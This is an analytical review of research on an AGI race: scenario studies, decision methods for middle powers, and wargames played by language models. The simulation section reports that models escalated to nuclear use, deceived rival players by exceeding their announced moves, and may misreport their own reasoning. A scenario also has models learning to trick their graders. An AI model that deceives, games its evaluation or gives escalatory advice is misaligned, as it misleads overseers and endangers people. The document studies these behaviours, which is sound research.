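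The fourth step has weaker support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements about what superintelligence could do in war, such as shooting down nuclear missiles, using cyberattacks to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or coordinating huge swarms of drones. These statements show that experts expect such weapons, but nobody has been able to test these predictions.

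The same survey describes a rival view, which it calls the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks but not to let one country defeat all others. If they are right, coming second in AI would be an economic setback rather than a final defeat, and a country that fell behind would have much less reason to attack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers a plateau in AI progress but offers no detailed forecast for it. It warns that weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, mass unemployment and targeted manipulation. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

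### Objections and replies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, argues that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, promoted almost entirely in the West. Amadori and colleagues reply that both governments have begun to show interest in such a race, citing Vice President Vance's commitment to American AI dominance and a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI and robotics. They also argue that if countries wait for agreement on how powerful AI will become, it may be too late to coordinate. This is a good reason to prepare for a race, but it doesn't show that both sides are in one. One would also expect an investment like China's from a government that wants AI as a general-purpose technology.

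Another objection is that a country or company might gain a decisive lead before anyone else noticed, so nobody would launch a preventive attack. In an online discussion of a related essay, Amadori calls this extremely unlikely, since a developer would need to gain an enormous lead without neglecting safety, and its government would probably take over the project. Even if it happened, he says, the winner would still have to impose its rule on everyone else. He thus concedes that war is avoidable in this case, but the result would be another of the three bad outcomes.

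The paper may also dismiss the chip-making countries too quickly. If superpowers need a few years to replace foreign suppliers, and AI progress is as rapid as the model assumes, the race could be over before they finish. In AI 2027, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes only nine months. Refusing to sell new chips would not switch off existing data centres, which limits the chip-making countries' leverage, but that leverage may be greatest in the fast scenario that the paper presents as most worrying.

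Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers could offer the United States chips in return for access to its best AI, and threaten to supply China instead if it refused. Later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States went back on the deal once it had superintelligence. Forethought admits that the threat to supply China is well outside what governments would now consider.

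Amadori and his co-authors later proposed a coalition of middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, impose sanctions that grow with each violation and, in extreme cases, claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's population and at least 20% of its economic output.

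Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises a paper from ControlAI and Conjecture that appears to be this proposal. He admires its honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would richly reward any member who defected. A co-author of the proposal has acknowledged a similar problem, that Washington could pressure members one at a time, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might hold a coalition together but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

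Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer American and Chinese AI development and focus on how AI will affect them. They could strengthen their defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and protect their economies from losing revenue to foreign AI companies. These measures would be useful whether AI progress is slow or fast, whereas the coalition is worth pursuing only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

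### Five futures from two axes

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. The centre sorts them by whether automated research leads quickly to general-purpose AI agents or progress levels off and leaves more specialised systems, and by whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

Two questions with two answers each give only four combinations, so other factors must separate at least two of the five scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe the method as expert consultation combined with morphological analysis, in which researchers list the uncertain factors, give each a few possible values and look for combinations that fit together. The team also borrowed the idea of tying new capabilities to particular military crises from RAND, and the combination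 of numbers and narrative from Shell's energy scenarios.

In the scenario called Plateau, the largest public models of mid-2026 use well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4, but good data runs short and the models learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, tries a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors flee, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

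The same training run leads to both endings, so its size does not determine what happens. The figures make the story concrete and let readers check it, but the authors decide whether the run works. Parts of the story have already turned out wrong. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026, while METR's measurements of November 2026 showed the length of tasks that AI can do doubling every 3.6 months. A plateau could still come later, but a European government could no longer plan around these dates.

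The two endings are more useful for testing policies. Suppose the EU encourages open models because they keep prices low and let public services protect their data. This policy does well in the first ending but contributes to a disaster in the second. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that open models need strong defences against misuse, and those defences would be worth having in either case. A reader who saw only one ending might have just decided for or against open models.

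### Canada's thirty combinations

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop. Its hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on the workshop and explains how the scenarios came about.

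The five scenarios come from the 30 possible combinations of three variables. The first is AI progress by 2030, which can take five paths, from a stall to superintelligence. The second is whether people can reliably control the resulting systems. The third is whether the most advanced AI belongs to many actors, two close rivals or a single leader.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main assumption | Main danger | Suggested response |
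|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is little better than today but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI falls short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors control superintelligence | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
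| Hyperpower | One actor controls superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

In Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that two superintelligent powers might settle into a stable balance, because neither could be confident of defeating the other without serious damage to itself. The three outcomes in the AI Scenarios paper don't include this possibility, because Amadori and his co-authors assume that a lead keeps widening. The difference matters for a middle power, which may be able to bargain with both sides if they are balanced.

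Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their scenarios because they are challenging and neglected, not because they are likely. They did not include AGI as a separate stage because they expect superintelligence to follow it almost immediately. They doubt that people could control superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on that control. Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios but only six of the 30 combinations, and neither share is an estimate of its probability.

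Their main recommendation is that governments start preparing for the whole range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Even a 5% chance, they argue, would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They also recommend that governments:

- limit AI that could help attackers cause mass harm, and promote reliable AI for ordinary use;
- decide where to restrict automation, for example in launching nuclear missiles;
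- negotiate arms control between the leading AI powers, and consider agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation;
- build checks that stop any one person, group or country from taking control through AI;
- prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

The report recommends that, if Washington and Beijing will not cooperate, other governments prepare agreements that the two could join later. Canada could do this in the scenarios where it has no superintelligence of its own. Some recommendations depend on the scenarios more than others. Better cyber defences would help even if AI progress stalled, while a ban on superintelligence matters only if someone could soon build it. The report does not reflect official Canadian policy, and it stresses that participants may not agree with all of it. It cites the AI Scenarios paper, the Centre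 for Future Generations and AI 2027 as examples of scenario work, so similar warnings in all four are not independent confirmation.

The choice of axes also determines whom a set of scenarios can help. RAND's eight AGI futures differ in how centralised AGI development is and how it affects US power. A Canadian official could use them, but would have to score them again by their effects on Canada. A future in which AGI makes the United States dominant would be a success on RAND's scale, but it might give Canada a stronger protector or leave it unable to refuse American demands.

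### Choosing a strategy without choosing a forecast

A government that has described several possible futures still needs a way to choose a strategy. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, such as planning water supplies for a changing climate. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of futures, rather than looking for the best strategy for the most likely one. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the strategy and test it again. They aim for a strategy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

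In a small invented example, a middle power can build advanced AI alone, align with a superpower, or hedge by buying an ally's AI while keeping some computing power and bargaining strength of its own. The table gives the payoff of each strategy in three futures, with the regret in brackets. Regret is how far the payoff falls short of the best available in that future.

| Strategy | Slow progress | One country dominates | Treaty | Largest regret |
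|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 6 (0) | 0 (5) | 4 (1) | 5 |
| Align | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 3 (2) | 3 |
| Hedge | 5 (1) | 3 (2) | 5 (0) | 2 |

Hedging has the smallest maximum regret. An adviser who considers only dominance, as someone persuaded by the AI Scenarios argument might, would choose to align, which gives the country 5 instead of 3 in that scenario. If progress were slow or the superpowers signed a treaty, aligning would give it 3 instead of the 5 it would get by hedging.

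Adding probabilities to the same table makes it possible to compare the strategies' expected payoffs. Hedging scores 2 points higher than aligning in the slow and treaty futures and 2 points lower under dominance, so aligning has the higher expected payoff only if dominance is more than 50% likely. Two officials who put the probability of dominance at 10% and 40% can therefore agree not to align. Building alone is the best choice only if slow progress is more than 50 percentage points more likely than dominance. If dominance has a 10% chance, for example, slow progress must be more than 60% likely.

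Averaging across scenarios is a poor substitute for these probabilities. With the three futures above, hedging averages 4.3 and aligning 3.7. If the adviser splits dominance into three scenarios with the same payoffs, aligning averages 4.2 across the five scenarios and hedging 3.8. The advice switches from hedging to aligning only because the adviser wrote more scenarios about one future. Anyone who averaged the five Ottawa scenarios, three of which are about superintelligence, could make the same mistake. Splitting a future does not change any option's largest regret.

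The regret rule has its own weakness, which is that a single extreme payoff can decide the result. If aligning were worth more than 6 under dominance, hedging's largest regret would exceed 3 and the rule would select aligning, however unlikely dominance was. The payoff of 5 also assumes that the patron wins and treats its ally well. Suppose aligning is worth nothing otherwise, while hedging is still worth 3. Aligning then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the patron both wins and treats its ally well is above 60%. A country with an even chance of backing the winner should therefore hedge, even if it is certain that someone will dominate.

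*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sullivan and Feldman that Kritik Bakış reprinted in 2026, comes close to robust decision-making. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university, they advise policymakers to choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. Robust decision-making does not need a base case, which helps a government whose experts disagree about which one to choose.

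Chatham House, a British policy institute, also declines to say which AGI scenario is most likely. It describes four ways for middle powers to build some AI capacity of their own. One is to specialise, so that other countries depend on them for a particular component or type of chip. This would fit the hedging strategy, though a country that becomes indispensable may face more pressure from both superpowers.

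### A map of AI sovereignty

Robust decision-making usually needs a model that can calculate how each strategy performs in each future. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) takes a step towards such a model by mapping what affects AI sovereignty, which it defines as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The map is a causal loop diagram, where arrows show which quantities raise or lower others, and a loop forms when an effect influences its own cause.

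The model's basic unit is the AI cabinet, which houses servers and needs chips, electricity and cooling water. A country's total computing power is the sum of the cabinets in its data centres. Training new models also takes data and skilled workers. As AI grows, it needs more of these inputs, and shortages encourage investment. New capacity takes time to arrive, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations, and growth stops if the capacity comes too late.

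A rival's progress can lead a government to invest more, which prompts the rival to do the same. Each government can also damage the other's inputs to AI through cyberattacks, economic pressure or force. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. A middle power that hosts an ally's data centres may gain access to AI but also become a target.

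Clancy and Naugle expect AI growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as shortages set in. Growth levels off later if the country can draw on foreign resources. This is very different from the AI Scenarios paper, in which the leader's advantage keeps widening. But Clancy and Naugle assume the curve's shape instead of calculating it. Their diagram contains one loop that accelerates growth and others that restrain it, and the arrows alone cannot show which will have the greater effect.

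Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's computing power that comes from its own sources. Suppose a country owns 0.5 units and rents 1.5 from an ally, so its sovereignty is 25%. If the ally cuts it off, its sovereignty rises to 100% while its computing power falls by three-quarters. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside total computing power, which they track separately.

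The supplementary material contains many of the numbers a simulation would use, but some need checking. It gives the electricity use of a rack as 30 to 100 kilowatts, and up to 250, then multiplies by four because a cabinet holds four servers. This probably counts the same electricity several times, because data centre engineers usually use "rack" to mean the whole cabinet, and four of the Nvidia servers in the example draw only about 40 kilowatts together. At 128 petaFLOPS per cabinet, a country would need about 7,800 cabinets to reach one zettaFLOPS (a million petaFLOPS). These would draw about 0.3 gigawatts at 40 kilowatts each, but 0.9 to 3.1 gigawatts at the multiplied figures of 120 to 400 kilowatts, and the difference could decide whether a small country can afford the plan.

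To produce forecasts, the model would need an equation for every arrow, with a strength and a delay. It would also need starting values for each country and rules for how governments choose between investing at home, buying abroad and attacking a rival. The current version leaves out competing uses of water and electricity, as well as future gains in AI efficiency, and either could move the point at which growth stops. Clancy and Naugle plan a simulation that would allow sensitivity analysis. They could, for example, calibrate it with data up to 2023 and validate it against later growth in computing power.

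To fit a middle power, the model would also need to represent an ally's strategy. It can include foreign AI as a resource that a country draws on, but it represents the strategies of only two governments, a nation and its adversary. For Canada or Germany, the most important decision may be an ally's choice of whether to keep supplying AI, raise the price or cut it off.

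## Crisis simulations played by language models

To change one assumption in a game with human players, a designer usually has to recruit more people. Games played by language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are much easier to repeat. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California expect these models to allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for people. They add that a designer can specify each player's background and record far more of the reasoning behind each move.

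Most of these simulations are about war rather than AGI, but a researcher who used models as players in an AGI race would face the same problems.

### From prompt to move

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large simulations of this kind. Each run has eight countries, loosely modelled on real ones and named after colours. The same language model plays all eight for 14 simulated days. The opening prompt puts the model in charge of its country's military and foreign-policy decisions and lists 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

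A second prompt, updated each day, describes the countries, their past actions and the consequences. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions and any messages to send. Fixed rules adjust quantities such as each country's military capacity. A separate model, GPT-3.5, decides the actions' other effects and summarises the results for the next day's prompt.

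The private reasoning is convenient evidence, but League and Dawson warn that models can misreport how they reached a decision.

### Early results

Rivera and colleagues tested five models that were current in 2023, with ten runs from each of three starting situations. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its score over the 14 simulated days. In runs that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

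Nuclear attacks were rare in those same runs, making up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. The exception was GPT-4-Base, with about 7%. This version of GPT-4 lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

Even the runs that began without a conflict included a source of one, because the designers gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order and others the goal of preserving it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

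Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to write privately about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

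Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a small change to the instructions can greatly change how much one model escalates. They did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so the lower escalation scores could reflect either good judgement or surrender.

### Models and human experts in the same crisis

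In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis to 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, and to three language models. An American carrier group meets Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, whatever the teams chose in the first, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. In the model runs, a single model simulated the whole team, including its discussion.

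GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. A match means only that the statistical test found no clear difference, and with 48 human teams the test could miss a moderate one.

The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When the researchers included these orders in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels.

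The simulated teammates rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they should. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They also compared teams made up entirely of strict pacifists with teams made up entirely of aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. A game designer could not have made these models act as a hawkish general and a cautious diplomat just by describing the characters that way.

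Country names in these simulations should also be read carefully. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), models bargain over Greenland. The paper warns that "Denmark" or "Russia" in its results refers to the prompt a model received, and that the results don't support claims about the real countries.

### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Over the 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

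One country has better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other has a larger army and a leader who takes risks. On each turn, both models go through the same steps:

1. They assess the crisis, their own judgement and the rival's credibility.
2. They predict the rival's next action and say how confident they are.
3. They announce what they intend to do.
4. They choose an action, which may differ from the announcement.

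Both models choose an action before either receives the other's choice. They choose from 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps that rise from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on cities. Whichever side chooses the more escalatory action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Once a model reaches the nuclear steps, an accident may raise its choice by one to three steps, and its rival has no way to distinguish this from a deliberate choice.

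Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (20 of 21) and threats of a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini did so deliberately once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2 to that level from a lower step the other two times. No model chose a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the rival de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The 95% figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon, because Payne's threshold covers every step from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of the higher steps are only threats to strike.

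The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in most of its mid- and high-level moves. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because its rivals exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it won six out of eight.

Payne concludes that the models reason in ways students of strategy would recognise, but that the taboo against using nuclear weapons does little to restrain them. A model that seems cautious in one setting may become dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. Payne also thinks such simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises, provided researchers calibrate them against human behaviour.

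### What Payne's rules rewarded

Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules help explain it. A model that concedes loses territory unless its rival concedes just as much, and deaths do not affect who wins. The briefings also discourage concessions. In one scenario, allies will defect if the player backs down. In another, the rival is about to launch a nuclear attack and "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". People playing to win under these rules might not concede much either, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

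The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. The scenarios with deadlines included the imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the player's government, while those without deadlines had lower stakes. Payne admits that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story. These games, like Intelligence Rising, also had a last turn, after which restraint could bring no reward.

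Payne's best reply is that the same rules produced very different games. In the scenario about wavering allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached the threat of a strategic strike in a 16-turn game. This is good evidence that the models differ, because the players faced the same crisis, as they did in CSIS's experiment on AI and deterrence. The 95% figure is much weaker evidence of how often these models would choose nuclear weapons under other rules.

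### Three explanations for escalation

League and Dawson expected nuclear escalation in their own game because they had read Rivera et al. and Payne. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis over a disputed border. The models set their own aims and could make any move they could describe. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson instructed Red to settle the dispute on its terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

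There are now three explanations for why models escalate:

| Suspected source | Main reason to suspect it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Different models played Payne's game very differently | Put several models in one game |
| Its training text | Writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve | Vary the text or the language while keeping the game fixed |
| The game | Red escalated after receiving an explicit goal | Vary the goals and the menu while keeping the model fixed |

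League and Dawson attribute the first explanation to Payne, whose account is more complicated. Payne suspects that training on human feedback, in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, made GPT-5.2 more restrained until a deadline overrode the effect.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour the second explanation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and commitment, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely appear in a model's training data.

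Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation and asked for tests of it. Their results show that training text cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 were presumably trained on much the same text, but only GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, however, because GPT-4-Base was poor at following instructions and received a shorter prompt.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) studies the influence of text in another way, by having nine models play the same game about a scarce resource and changing only the language of the prompt. If a model's decision changes with the language, the game's rules alone cannot explain it. The paper's full title implies that models are less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when prompted in Japanese.

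To test the third explanation, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one version of one model in one scenario. The designer would vary whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. Suppose that nuclear use occurred in the following shares of runs:

| | Players choose their goals | Designer sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | 10% | 70% |
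| Menu of moves | 15% | 75% |

In these invented results, setting the goal adds 60 percentage points and using a menu adds only five, so the goal would be the main cause. If all four figures were near 75%, the model or its training text would be the suspected cause. Runs with one model cannot show which of those two is responsible, so League and Dawson would later repeat the runs with several models. With 100 runs in each cell, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two cells, but not one of 60.

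League and Dawson's existing runs are only weak evidence. They played each version just a few times, and they caution that they do not know whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. If Red still had free-form moves in the third version, as their account suggests, then models can choose to use nuclear weapons without being given a menu of moves.

### A model as the adversary

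A designer can also steer a model towards caution. George Mason University's National Security Institute did this, partly by accident, in a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and priorities, and included a penalty for escalation based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

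When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage. The officers disagreed about whether to press on or hold back. They and four outside specialists on Russia recognised the model's mixture of pressure and deniability as typical of Moscow.

They also found the model too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it showed none of the volatility or personal brinkmanship that the specialists associate with Vladimir Putin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty, which encouraged caution, and partly to such models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

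The test relied on expert opinion because real Russian officials were not available. A game designer can use a model that satisfies Western specialists instead of finding people to play Russia, but the model may only reproduce what those specialists already believe.

The institute had found an even more cautious model in an earlier game. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that GPT-4 and a human team each played a committee of American officials in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The human team threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while GPT-4 mostly sought talks. The team playing China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu as a first step towards invading Taiwan.

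There was only one game of each kind, and Americans played China. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that models always escalate more than people do. It also shows why a model's escalation score is a poor measure of how dangerous its advice is, since one side's restraint may encourage the other to attack.

### A thousand runs of one player

A researcher who runs a model 1,000 times and sees it escalate in 800 runs can be quite sure of the model's underlying rate. The usual 95% interval is about 77% to 82%. But if real governments would escalate in only 30% of such crises, the result is still about 50 points too high, and further runs will not correct it. The error in an average has two parts:

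error = bias + chance variation

More runs reduce chance variation in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, but they don't reduce bias. League and Dawson compare this bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which adds the same few ounces every time the steak is weighed. People have biases too, but these differ from person to person, so some cancel out across many players.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) shows how much results can depend on the choice of model. Chupilkin wrote 640 versions of a decision about whether to invade another country and put each to GPT-4o mini 100 times. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's average willingness to invade was 34.9, with a margin of error of less than 0.2. In a repeat with other models, GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.1. These differences between models were far larger than the sampling error, which is all that extra runs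 could have reduced.

The models' answers were more alike on what makes an invasion attractive. Strong support at home and a good chance of victory generally had the largest effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, since better odds of victory made its answers slightly less favorable to invasion.

Using several models would reveal some biases, but not those the models share from training on similar text. League and Dawson therefore want to calibrate the models against external benchmarks such as human play, game-theoretic solutions or historical cases.

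Simulations played by language models are difficult to validate against historical cases. The models' training data contain most of recorded history, so a model that reproduces a famous crisis may only be recalling it. When League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames with models, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

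League and Dawson propose starting with the exact historical situation and changing it in small steps until the model stops following the historical record. An AGI race has no such record, but widely read scenarios describe one. A model trained on AI 2027 might play OpenBrain and DeepCent much as that scenario portrays them, and a researcher could mistake the repetition for a new result.

### Leaders with AI advisers

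Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic pressure, and that a game without people provides evidence only about the models. Human games take a lot of work, as Reddie knows from helping to design the nuclear game SIGNAL. He and Panda would use language models to reduce that work by drafting scenarios, anticipating players' questions and sorting through notes afterwards.

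League and Dawson agree that such games show little about how people would fight a war, but argue that the behaviour of models is worth studying for its own sake because leaders will increasingly make decisions with AI advice. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk, not by deciding when to launch.

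This is a good reason to study models, but it calls for a different experiment. To learn how AI advice affects leaders, a designer would need to compare human teams that have an AI adviser with similar teams that don't. The 2024 report by Jaffer and Jones offers a little evidence. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a public communications campaign that the human team had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if an aide or an AI had raised them. It is not known how they would have responded to a suggestion to attack.

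Which model a government uses for advice could matter as much as whether it uses one at all. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* warns that if every adviser in a government uses the same model, they will all bring the same geopolitical assumptions.

### Models that play out AI policy

A few simulations from 2026 include decisions about AI itself. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models play a game about the United States, China and Taiwan. The options for the United States include cutting exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10%, by 50% or completely. An instructor rated the severity of each option, from medium for the smallest cut to high for a complete halt. Any measure of escalation built on these ratings would therefore depend on the instructor's judgement, for example about whether a chip embargo is more aggressive than a reconnaissance mission.

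*Humans Are More Diverse* puts leading models in an idealised race to develop AI. According to its title, the models adopt extreme policies and vary less than people do. If models generally behave this way, they would be poor substitutes for the officials in RAND's exercises, whose disagreements were the most useful result.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) comes closest to validating its simulations. Its system, PolicyCast, draws on 1,260 real AI policies and 711 expert analyses. For each policy, a model receives the text, earlier events and profiles of the people and organisations involved, all dated before the decision. The researchers then compare its predictions with evidence collected afterwards.

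Dating the evidence solves only part of the problem, because a model may have learned the outcome during training, so the safest test uses decisions made after the model's training data end. A good score on this test would be evidence that models can anticipate how companies, campaigners and governments react to AI regulation. It would be much weaker evidence about how Washington would respond to a Chinese crash programme, because none of the 1,260 policies was a response to one.

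## How game results mislead, and how well they have predicted

Nobody can yet compare a game about an AGI race with a real race. However, some older wargames covered a war that the United States went on to fight, and researchers have tested role-play forecasts against disputes with known outcomes. This record is small, but it gives some idea of when to believe a game's result.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

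Between 1962 and 1967, senior American officials played a series of classified wargames about Vietnam called Sigma. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) lists the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the air force general Curtis LeMay among the players. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game had two moves and three teams of about 15 players. It used free adjudication, meaning that umpires used their judgement to decide what each move achieved.

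In the 1962 game, the communist side planned to outlast the Americans and win "even though it might take years". It thought the American team was only trying not to lose. The game's lesson was that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time. In later games, the American teams repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up and never succeeded. Reports on the games also warned about Congress and public opinion. The United States began sustained bombing in 1965 and eventually had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, but Saigon fell in 1975.

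Two of the players, CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball, wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless and biased, partly because they gave too little weight to air power. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. *1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM* (Kempster, 1985) reports that the former State Department official Robert Johnson thought the president probably did read the findings of a 1964 game and the study around it.

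Robert Johnson led the task force behind that study. Its members doubted from the start that bombing would make Hanoi give in, so the game's agreement with them is not fully independent support. They also could offer no other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Robert Johnson later said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", which may explain the decision better than any flaw in the game.

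The complaint about air power was reasonable, because the result depended on how much damage the umpires thought bombing would do. The best way to answer it would have been to run the game again with much more effective bombing and see whether North Vietnam still held out.

Schneider and Ganz stress that the findings stayed the same even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. That makes the series stronger evidence than any single game. But Sigma is famous because it turned out to be right. If 20 games each had a 10% chance of resembling later events by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. To judge how well Pentagon games predict, a historian would need a list of all of them, including those that described wars that never happened.

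Some correct predictions are also more impressive than others. The Hoover Institution says the Sigma games correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang, but many of the players worked for the government that would choose those dates. They had no such inside knowledge of how Hanoi would respond, so predicting that correctly counts for more.

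### Millennium Challenge 2002

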